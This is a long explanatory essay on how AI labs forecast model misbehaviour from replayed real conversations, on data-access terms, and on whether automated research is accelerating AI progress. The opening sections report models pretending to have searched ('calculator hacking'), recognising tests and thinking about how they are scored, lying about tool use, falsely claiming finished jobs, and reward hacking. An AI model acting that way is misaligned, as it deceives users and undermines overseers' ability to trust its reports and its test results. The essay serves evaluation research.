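The worst forecast concerned a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Starting with GPT-5.1, models sometimes used their web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if they had searched. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Instead, it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

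The forecast errors could have arisen because users asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the model works. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in real conversations between users and GPT-5.4. The test used the messages that users had actually sent to GPT-5.4, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated conditions. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers estimate that their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 if the conditions had been perfect. They suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

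Old conversations still worked for testing these models because what people asked changed little from one model to the next. That may not be true for a model with new abilities. If an agent becomes able to manage a whole shop, its users will start conversations that nobody has had before.

The method's best result was detecting this same habit, calculator hacking. When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their automatic search for new faults found it, although OpenAI had not been looking for it at the time. It was the only significant new fault of this kind that they knew of in ChatGPT over the period, so the search was tested on only one case. The fault was also fairly common, and a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million.

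### Why real openings look less like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To find out how easily models can tell the difference, researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, including all of those from SWE-bench, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

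The model's written reasoning suggests that it mostly recognized tests by obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Test authors have to invent a situation, and they usually leave such signs in it. In a replayed conversation, a real person wrote the user's messages for their own reasons, and any vagueness, mistakes and earlier replies remain. The new model sees almost exactly what it would see after release, with few signs that it is being tested. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved people trying out the model or doing their homework.

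A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the models' reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone would check or score the work. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 76% in a group of tests designed to tempt models into reward hacking. Developers therefore have a reason to distrust good behaviour on such tests, but the tests are still useful for situations too rare or dangerous to wait for.

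The simulation may lose this advantage when a model uses tools. A replayed conversation about a recipe contains everything the model needs, but an agent that tries to open a file and finds it missing has a clue that something is wrong.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that other researchers have used for training. They had each new model rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of those conversations.

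The error of a forecast is the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast, so a forecast of 10 cases is equally wrong whether the truth is 30 or 3.3. Forecasts from recent private conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and forecasts from WildChat by a factor of 2.44. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

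Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined more models and found that forecasts were typically off by about threefold. That is surprisingly accurate, given that the conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most had no more than two messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An outside auditor could use the method to tell a fault that affects one reply in a thousand from one that affects one in a hundred thousand, but not to reliably confirm that a developer had halved a fault's rate. Individual forecasts could be much less accurate than the typical one, since the range that contained 95% of them extended to errors of about elevenfold.

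The forecasts were least accurate for six faults that arise mainly when a model acts as an agent, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other faults. They must have used a different measure for this comparison, because they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold for all the misalignment faults, which include these six. The forecasts were weak here because hardly anybody in WildChat asks the model to run a program or spend an hour on a task, so it seldom has a chance to lie about having done so.

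Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's graders see. Hiding it raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and accuracy fell much more for cases where a model concealed its uncertainty. A grader can't easily tell that a confident answer is dishonest without knowing that the model had doubts.

Because WildChat is public, the researchers could also use it to compare different companies' models. They gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four labs and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. The resulting ranking put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order as a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest this may be because everyday conversations reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults.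 If the second explanation is right, we can learn little about rare disasters from the agreement.

### From misbehaviour to long tasks

A developer can often recognise misbehaviour in a single reply. If a model debugging an engineer's code says it has run a test, a grader can check the record to see whether it did, without knowing how to fix the bug or what the engineer would have said next. Researchers who tried simulating several turns found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

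To test a model on a long task, the developer has to let it work until the job is done. A recorded conversation with an older model is of little use after the first reply, because the engineer was answering the old model's questions and the new model may ask different ones. Once the new model changes a file, the rest of the recorded session will also be out of date. The developer can still take the problem from the start of a real session, but needs another way to judge the solution.

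OpenAI has solved part of this for programming. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict, so the researchers had a second model simulate the agent's tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some network services. They tested this on about 120,000 of OpenAI employees' Codex sessions. A third model then compared each simulated ending with the real one and tried to identify which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about as often as it would by chance.

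That is a demanding test of realism, but a realistic session can still end with a bad repair, because the simulated payment provider may not retry at midnight as the real one does. To measure ability, the developer would also need someone to play the engineer and a judge who could tell whether the double charges had stopped. The developer would then have to publish the expected success rate on long tasks and compare it with what customers experience, as OpenAI did for misbehaviour.

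Such a test would need much less data than the forecasts of misbehaviour, though each data point would cost far more. A fault that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies would appear about once in 2,900 conversations, so counting such faults takes the traffic of a mass-market product. If an agent succeeds at about half of its long tasks, 400 tasks are enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. A lab could get 400 tasks from a few dozen firms, or from freelancers, as the Remote Labor Index did.

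Choosing between two similar versions of a model is harder. If one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 52%, and each gets different jobs, a developer needs about 5,000 jobs per version to distinguish the difference from chance. The developer needs fewer if both versions attempt the same jobs, which is easy with a replayable test but seldom possible with live customers.

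## Who can obtain real-world data

A lab with many business customers probably handles 400 long tasks every few minutes, but it usually has no right to learn from them. When the online shop's engineer asks an agent to fix the double charging, the company running the model has to process the shop's code and payment logs. Its contract with the shop determines whether it may also store them and whether it may train on them.

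### What the terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar policies. They may train on data from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but they don't train on data from business accounts unless the customer opts in.

| Product | Training by default | What the customer can change | How long the company keeps the data | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes | Opt out, or use temporary chats | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat, with exceptions | March 2026 (training rule) |
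| OpenAI business plans and API | No | Opt in | API logs for up to 30 days; business chats until someone deletes them | API rule since March 2023 |
| Claude, personal | Yes | Opt out, or use incognito chats | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; up to 30 days after deletion | October 2025 |
| Claude business plans and API | No | Opt in | API data for up to 30 days; other chats until someone deletes them | June 2025 |
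| Gemini app, personal | Yes | Switch off "Keep Activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read | June and July 2026 |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | No | Administrators can change the retention period | 18 months by default | Mid-2026 |

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has by default not trained its models on data sent through its API, the interface other companies use to build products. The same default applies to its business plans, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on 13 March 2026. OpenAI also does not train on temporary chats in ChatGPT, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

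Anthropic used to train on personal chats only if the user opted in. It now trains on them unless the user opts out, a change that Wheeler (2025) recorded in August 2025 in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* and that Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) put into effect on 8 October. Even if a user opts out, Anthropic will still train on a conversation if the user rates an answer in it or if Anthropic's systems flag it for a safety review. A single thumbs-up gives Anthropic the entire conversation, which it may store for five years. A user who opts out later can stop future training, but *How long do you store my data?* explains that the data will remain in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

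In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded that Gemini app users who switch off "Keep Activity" keep their future chats out of Google's training unless they send feedback. Google said on a page dated 24 March 2025 that it would still store such chats for up to 72 hours, and that deleting a chat would not remove a copy that a human reviewer had already read. Terms.Law found both rules still in place on 27 June 2026. BAA Atlas' *Does Google Gemini train on your data?* reports that Google doesn't use the prompts of Google Workspace business users to train models outside the customer's own domain.

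Google may use prompts that developers send through the free tier of its Gemini API to improve its products, as ConductAtlas noted in May 2026. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* rule this out for the paid tier.

In 2025, Cursor, which trains its coding agent on live sessions, offered a privacy mode that kept a user's code out of training. The company has since changed owners, so this policy may be different now.

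### Why the best records stay out

When Anthropic announced its new consumer terms, it gave debugging as an example of what it hoped to learn from, saying that a developer who fixes code with a model produces "valuable signals" for similar tasks (quoted in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*). But a lot of debugging happens at companies, and the new terms don't apply to business accounts.

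In privacy law terms, the customer on those accounts is the "controller" of the data, and Anthropic is only a "processor" that handles it on the customer's behalf. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, also classed whatever a business submitted as that business's confidential information. The shop has good reasons to want this, because its payment logs contain its customers' details and its code might help a competitor.

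A lab may not get the most useful part of the record even from a personal account with training switched on. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, training data excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive. If the engineer connected Claude to the shop's payment records, Anthropic could train on the complaint that retried cards were still causing double charges, but not on the records confirming it, unless someone had copied them into the chat.

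The rules depend on the type of account, not the type of work. If a freelance engineer repairs the shop's code with Claude Code on a personal Pro plan, the consumer terms apply, and Anthropic may train on the session unless the engineer has opted out. The terms also make the engineer responsible for having permission to share the code. Labs therefore probably get a fair amount of professional work from freelancers and very small firms, and much less from banks and hospitals.

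Businesses can volunteer their data. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a Development Partner Program, whose members let the company train on what they submit. OpenAI lets API customers share their inputs, outputs and evaluation data. The evaluation data could be especially useful. If the shop shared a test it had written of how well an agent handles refunds, OpenAI would get both a problem and a way to judge the answer.

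A lab can also require customers to accept data terms to use its best models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), even for most customers who had agreements that it would keep nothing. Anthropic keeps the data to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests, and the policy doesn't let it train on the data. But customers had to accept the new terms to use those models. Labs would be applying the same kind of pressure if, as Patel predicts, they withheld their best models from firms that refuse to share data.

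### The CRISPR dispute

Scientists who show a model unpublished work have to rely on these rules to protect their discoveries. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

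Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the complaint in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

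Anthropic's consumer terms allow more than that statement suggests. For almost a year before the announcement, they had let the company train on personal chats unless users opted out. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the Copenhagen team's work, because the terms only permit training, and the team may have opted out or used a business account. The statement may also have referred only to the model that ran the search. But if it was about Claude in general, it is hard to reconcile with a policy that Anthropic introduced so that users' conversations could improve future models.

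OpenAI's published accounts of its training data show a similar mismatch. *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists public information, partnerships, and material from the company's own researchers as sources. It omits ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI's consumer page includes.

Even if Anthropic had trained on the chats, that wouldn't prove that Claude got the idea from them, because a search of the same databases could turn up the same enzymes independently. Outsiders can't inspect a lab's training data, so the Copenhagen team has to rely on the lab's account of what happened. Scientific credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, and a lab that can run hundreds of agents at once may publish very quickly.

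A research group can reduce the risk by using a business account or switching training off, and by not rating the answers. The exception for feedback applies to business accounts too, but according to the commercial-customer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can disable the rating buttons.

### Buying, licensing and recording

A lab without enough suitable customers can buy a company that has them. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, obtained an option in April to buy Cursor for $60 billion and exercised it in June. *SpaceX Has Officially Acquired AI Coding Startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reported on 15 August that the purchase was complete.

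Neither company's reported motives for the deal included users' data. Cursor said a shortage of computing power had held back its own models, according to The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap*. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* emphasised SpaceX's aims of catching up in coding and replacing the dozens of engineers and data staff xAI had lost. Outsiders have therefore only inferred that data was a motive, but the inference is reasonable because the two companies trained Grok 4.5 on Cursor data.

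By June, before the purchase was complete, Cursor's employees had already spent weeks in xAI's offices working on a joint model. A partnership can thus give a lab some of what an acquisition would. A buyer would normally inherit any privacy promises the company had made to its customers.

Labs also pay to license archives for the data in them. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) analysed 73 public data deals and found that the terms were often opaque. Finished documents seldom show the work process, so labs and their suppliers also pay people who know how the work was done. Professionals turned their own past work into test tasks for GDPval, and freelancers supplied finished projects and the clients' briefs for the Remote Labor Index.

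Some data suppliers approach businesses directly. The Information's *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* describes Robby Hogle, who runs a heating and air-conditioning company with 14 employees in Michigan. In June 2026 the data-labelling start-up micro1 asked Hogle to test AI models on the heating company's own work, such as processing invoices, filling out credit applications and doing payroll. Hogle comes up with tedious tasks and ranks how well different models do them, without knowing whose models they are. The lab that made a model can therefore get real problems, and rankings from someone who knows the work, without having the company as a customer.

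People who sell their expertise this way may also have to hand over a lot of personal information. In March 2026 hackers took an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor, a large supplier to AI labs. Plaintiffs in a class action allege that the stolen data included passport scans, interview recordings and facial biometrics, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor said the breach had affected only a very limited subset of sensitive information.

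Recording people at their computers would capture steps that don't appear in the finished work. Forethought proposes doing this on a large scale. Anthropic can already obtain a limited version from personal users, because the data it may train on include sessions with Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser. A full recording of an office worker's screen is harder to justify. The worker's consent wouldn't be enough, because the recording would include messages from colleagues and customers who had not agreed to take part.

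Labs have the most freedom to use data from their own operations. OpenAI tested its simulated tools on its own employees' coding sessions. Its stated purpose was to predict how models would behave, and training on those sessions would be a further step. But a lab's own records cover a narrow range of work. Reed suggests that labs may therefore take over whole industries one at a time, since a lab that ran a business would own all of its records. This is a prediction, and none of the acquisitions or partnerships described here shows a lab taking over an industry for that reason.

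### What data holders can charge

Organisations that hold such records ought to be in a strong position if models need them, and Reed thinks they have far more power than they realise. He says Ukraine is already using its leverage, and that Europe could do the same with data from its long history of science and industry.

The available prices only partly support this. Jia and colleagues found that most of the value in the 73 deals they examined went to aggregators, the companies that collect data from many sources, while documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. Aggregators are data holders, so the finding fits Reed's claim for organisations with large collections but counts against it for the people whose work fills them. The evidence is indirect, because a writer's royalties may be a poor guide to what a manufacturer could charge for its production records.

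The $150,000 in The Information's headline would be a substantial sum for a small heating company, especially for records that might otherwise earn nothing. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain heard, the same money would buy 75 to 750 built tasks. But the price doesn't suggest that the seller could dictate terms to a lab. Many heating companies process invoices and run payrolls, so a buyer can go elsewhere if one asks too much.

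Intermediaries are doing better. Mercor reached $2 billion in annualised revenue in June 2026, up from $1 billion the year before, and its co-founder Brendan Foody claims that its customers include every "Mag Seven" technology company except Tesla. Mercor has to pay its experts out of that revenue, but the growth shows that labs will spend heavily on expert work when somebody gathers it and puts it into a usable form. Whoever converts raw records into that form will have some bargaining power for as long as the conversion is needed.

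The Cursor deal doesn't show what the data alone were worth, because the $60 billion price also paid for the company's engineers, its customers and a business with $3 billion in annualised revenue at the end of April.

Sellers have other disadvantages. A lab can train on a sample to find out how much it helps, while the seller has no comparable way to learn what the data are worth. Many deals are secret, which makes it harder to look up a going rate. Once a lab has trained on a set of records, the owner can't take them back to negotiate a better price.

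*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that people and organisations that produce information should negotiate together through trusted intermediaries. If heating companies did this, a lab would find it harder to play one firm off against another. It would work only if most of the firms with similar records joined and the lab couldn't get the same practice from a simulation or from firms in another country.

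Reed's suggestion is most convincing where there is no good substitute. Few organisations besides Ukraine's armed forces can show how a new drone performs in their war, and few companies besides TSMC know how to run its factories. The online shop is in a much weaker position because thousands of other shops have similar payment logs. The payment provider serving all those shops could ask for far more, since it can see which faults recur across them and whether each repair worked.

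## How the supply of real-world signal affects the pace of automated AI research

A lab that can't get real-world data such as a shop's payment logs still has its own code, records of past experiments, and staff who report a model's mistakes. How much these help depends on what the lab is trying to speed up. Forecasts of rapid progress often conflate three claims: that AI will speed up AI research, that models will quickly get better at tasks a lab can measure, and that they will quickly get better at everything.

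To speed up AI research, labs need code that runs, experiments with numerical results and people who can tell a promising idea from a poor one, all of which they have in-house. To make AI better at measurable tasks, they need problems that come with a score, and they can build or buy most of those. To make AI better at everything, they would also need evidence of outcomes in places such as hospitals, courts and shops, which they have for only a few kinds of work.

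### How much of the research AI already does

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures are a poor measure of how much faster the research went, because people produce more code when it takes less effort, including code they wouldn't have written by hand. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase earlier in the year and acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that this overstated the gain in productivity. In a calculation that appears in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase implied that individual researchers had become more than twice as productive.

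Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and had some part in over 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). It put the share that Claude led in February at under 1%. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the figure depends on how those models define leading. The gap between 26% and 90% fits Anthropic's description of Claude as able to match or beat a skilled person at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but much worse at choosing goals. Greenblatt hoped to train that kind of judgement with records of past runs.

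METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It published its findings on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained on its index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

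The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a far higher number from informal polls, in which Anthropic employees with the company's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration. The rest would be time the company spends on things AI hasn't sped up, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

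METR saw no sign that a shortage of data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, although its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times and it wasn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The findings don't prove that a lab can speed up its research without customers, because Anthropic had a great many throughout the period. They paid for its computing, and its consumer terms let it train on some of their chats. No leading lab has tried to do without customers, so nobody knows how much slower Anthropic's research would have gone without them.

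### Predicting code that nobody outside has seen

OpenAI's main measure of progress in pretraining shows how a lab can have a real-world target without customers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict a held-out sample of the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss in pretraining. For a text of *N* tokens it is

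−(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 one of 40%. The model that began solving open mathematics problems, at about 0.76, gave it 47%.

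OpenAI's engineers wrote this code because they needed it, so it has the odd conventions and half-finished repairs that the designer of a practice task would leave out. It is private, so its files shouldn't turn up in training data scraped from the web. Scoring a new model on it takes no raters or customers, as with any pretraining text. Any organization with a large codebase, such as another lab or a bank, could do the same.

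Perplexity doesn't measure whether the code was any good. If the shop's engineer originally wrote the line that charges customers twice, a model gets a lower loss on that file by predicting the faulty line. Pachocki accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. He values it because new abilities have appeared as it fell, though nobody could predict which ones.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

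OpenAI attributes what looks like AI speeding up its own development mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. It gives automation a smaller part, although AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a plausible explanation for the abrupt change. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with spare computing power to use on it. The graph itself may also be misleading, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token is not comparable if the tokens differ. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement,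 but Mowshowitz doubts this.

So the sevenfold figure is poor evidence that automated research has already taken off. Pachocki's prediction is more relevant to the isolated lab. He expects that AI could produce a large number of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. An agent can look for a better pretraining method without any users by training a small model, measuring its loss on held-out code and trying again, although small-scale results may not hold at full size.

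### What the loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for the shared limits on AI development that Pachocki proposed, because it doesn't account for RL. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

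| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict code almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

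Kaplan also expects labs to game the measure, as Goodhart's law would predict. A lab that wanted to look advanced could lower its loss by adding training text that resembles the test files. If the measure were used to enforce a limit, a lab would want its loss to look high and could put its effort into RL instead. Kaplan worries about that outcome because flawed RL environments can encourage reward hacking.

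Pachocki concedes the main point by listing advances outside pretraining among the things that perplexity does not capture. The objection also matters for the supply of data, because a lab can take its pretraining target from files it already has, but the 22 points that separate GPT-4o from o3 came largely from training that needs tasks and rewards. The capability score is also incomplete, because an index of benchmarks covers only work that somebody has found a way to score.

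There is some evidence that progress has sped up mainly where labs focus their RL. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs may not have focused their RL on such tasks. This evidence is limited because it rests on one exception, and the tasks still involve programming.

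METR similarly cautioned that the doubling it found might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier ones, AP reported. Naam's comparison of forecasts with OpenAI's internal data is consistent with this caveat. Naam writes that from June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need, grew much more slowly than forecasters had projected. Both findings concern work inside AI companies, where models ought to have the greatest advantage.

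Little direct evidence supports the claim that everything will improve quickly. Performance on measurable tasks is improving faster, and AI probably causes most of that speedup at Anthropic. METR didn't test whether a model that improves twice as fast on benchmarks also improves twice as fast at running a shop.

### The speed-ups in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, uses a "progress multiplier" to estimate how much AI might speed up AI research. A multiplier of 5 means that a lab makes as much progress on algorithms in one month with AI as it would in five months without AI. The forecast's estimates are about 5 for an AI that codes better than any human, 25 for one that matches the best human researchers at all of AI research, 250 for one far better than those researchers, and 2,000 for full superintelligence.

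METR's estimate is not directly comparable, because it counts progress from all sources. *AI 2027* estimated that about half of recent progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing. If that is right, and computing kept growing at its usual rate, a doubling overall means that Anthropic's algorithms were improving three times as fast as before (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If AI caused only 80% of the increase, it alone would have multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by about 2.6. The fictional leading lab in the scenario reaches a multiplier of 3 in January 2027, so Mowshowitz has a case for describing the real pace as several months ahead of the scenario.

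The lab in the scenario gets data from the outside world by paying billions of dollars for people to record themselves doing long tasks. It also generates large amounts of synthetic data and trains its model almost continuously on a growing set of difficult problems. The scenario therefore assumes that money and computing can buy whatever practice the models need.

The forecast time between milestones is an estimate of how long human researchers would take, divided by the multiplier. This calculation rests on a less visible assumption, that every part of that time shrinks. An experiment that took a week of coding may take an hour, but a customer who renews a subscription every six months will still renew on the same schedule.

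### What waiting does to a speed-up

Suppose a share *f* of the time it takes to develop some ability goes on waiting for feedback from outside the lab, and the rest of the work runs *s* times faster. The new total is *f* + (1 − *f*)/*s* of the old one, so the overall speed-up is

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Computer scientists use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can run in parallel. The table applies it to three of the multipliers from *AI 2027*. The values of *f* are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

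| Share of time waiting on outside feedback | Rest runs 5 times faster | Rest runs 25 times faster | Rest runs 250 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a fraction *f* of research time is spent waiting for real-world signal, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/*f*, however capable the researchers become. When waiting takes 20% of the original time, speeding up the rest of the work 250-fold instead of 25-fold barely changes the overall speed-up. Even 5% is enough to cut a 25-fold speed-up by more than half, and waiting would then take up 57% of the remaining time because the other work would be so much faster.

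For AI research itself, *f* is probably close to zero, since a lab can measure loss or the speed of a program without asking anyone. Reed makes this exception for coding, but he argues, in effect, that *f* is large for most other work. A lab developing a model to set the online shop's prices has to find out what customers do, and in drug development, waiting could take up most of the time. Because a single figure for "AI progress" averages over these different kinds of work, it doesn't describe any of them well.

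Estimating *f* for even one ability is hard, because researchers don't usually record the time they spend waiting, and they do other work while they wait. Today's share may also be misleading. A lab with plenty of slow in-house work has no reason to hurry its customers, so it may tolerate delays that it would eliminate once they became the main obstacle.

Automating research does not shorten the wait for a real-world outcome. Suppose that developing a good pricing model would take two years at today's pace, including a six-month wait to see whether customers renew. If the other 18 months of work runs 25 times faster, it takes about three weeks. The whole project then takes about 6.7 months, which is 3.6 times as fast as today.

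If the lab instead needs three rounds of results, and uses each round to decide what to try next, waiting takes 18 months of the two years and the speed-up falls to 1.3.

Running trials in parallel reduces the number of rounds but not the length of each one. The shop could offer ten prices to ten groups of customers at once and learn in six months what would take five years if it tried them one after another. It can't do this when the options affect one another, as in a price war, or when it has too few customers to detect differences between the groups' responses.

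Past records can shorten the wait for real outcomes, as they did for the forecasting models trained on old news, but only for prices that some shop has already charged. A good simulation would also shorten it, provided someone had checked the simulated renewals against real ones. The lab could also act on an early sign, such as how many customers cancel in the first month. But it would then be training on a proxy again, and a model might learn to reduce cancellations by hiding the cancel button.

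Slow feedback also becomes outdated. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. At that rate, a lab that released a pricing agent and waited six months to see whether customers renewed would have several newer models. As with Cursor's older sessions, the renewal data would be a poor reward for the current model, though still a useful test of what customers want.

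### Limits from computing power

Automated researchers would also have to wait for chips. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named computing power for large experiments, the time experiments take, and the collection of real-world data as possible bottlenecks. They expected AI to help most with small experiments, where most of the work is coding. Large experiments mainly require computing power, and some algorithms work only at large scale.

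Economists often describe such a limit with a formula in which two inputs partly replace each other. With research labour *L* and computing *K*, both set to 1 today and given equal weight, progress runs at a rate of

(½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The parameter *ρ* measures how well one input can replace the other. If it is negative, extra labour using the same chips can speed up research only up to a limit. That limit is 2 times when *ρ* is −1, 4 times when it is −0.5 and 32 times when it is −0.2, so small disagreements about *ρ* lead to very different estimates of the possible speed-up.

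*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace computing more easily in AI research than economists have found for the equivalent inputs in other fields, and that there is a good chance limited computing won't slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. Smarter researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI finds the case for a computing bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky. It adds that earlier models of a software explosion ignored innovations that help only at large scale, and that including them would make the bottleneck tighter.

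Such an explosion also requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Participants in a workshop held by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, disagreed widely about whether automation would make progress keep accelerating or level off. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the workshop report, warns that new data may not settle the disagreement because the participants started from such different assumptions.

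Computing will probably be the first limit on pretraining research, where feedback comes from a lab's own files. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so each agent's share of the chips for its experiments may already be shrinking. For work with slow outcomes, waiting for results would limit progress long before computing did. With *ρ* at −0.2, computing would allow a 32-fold speed-up, but waiting for 20% of the time would allow only a fivefold one.

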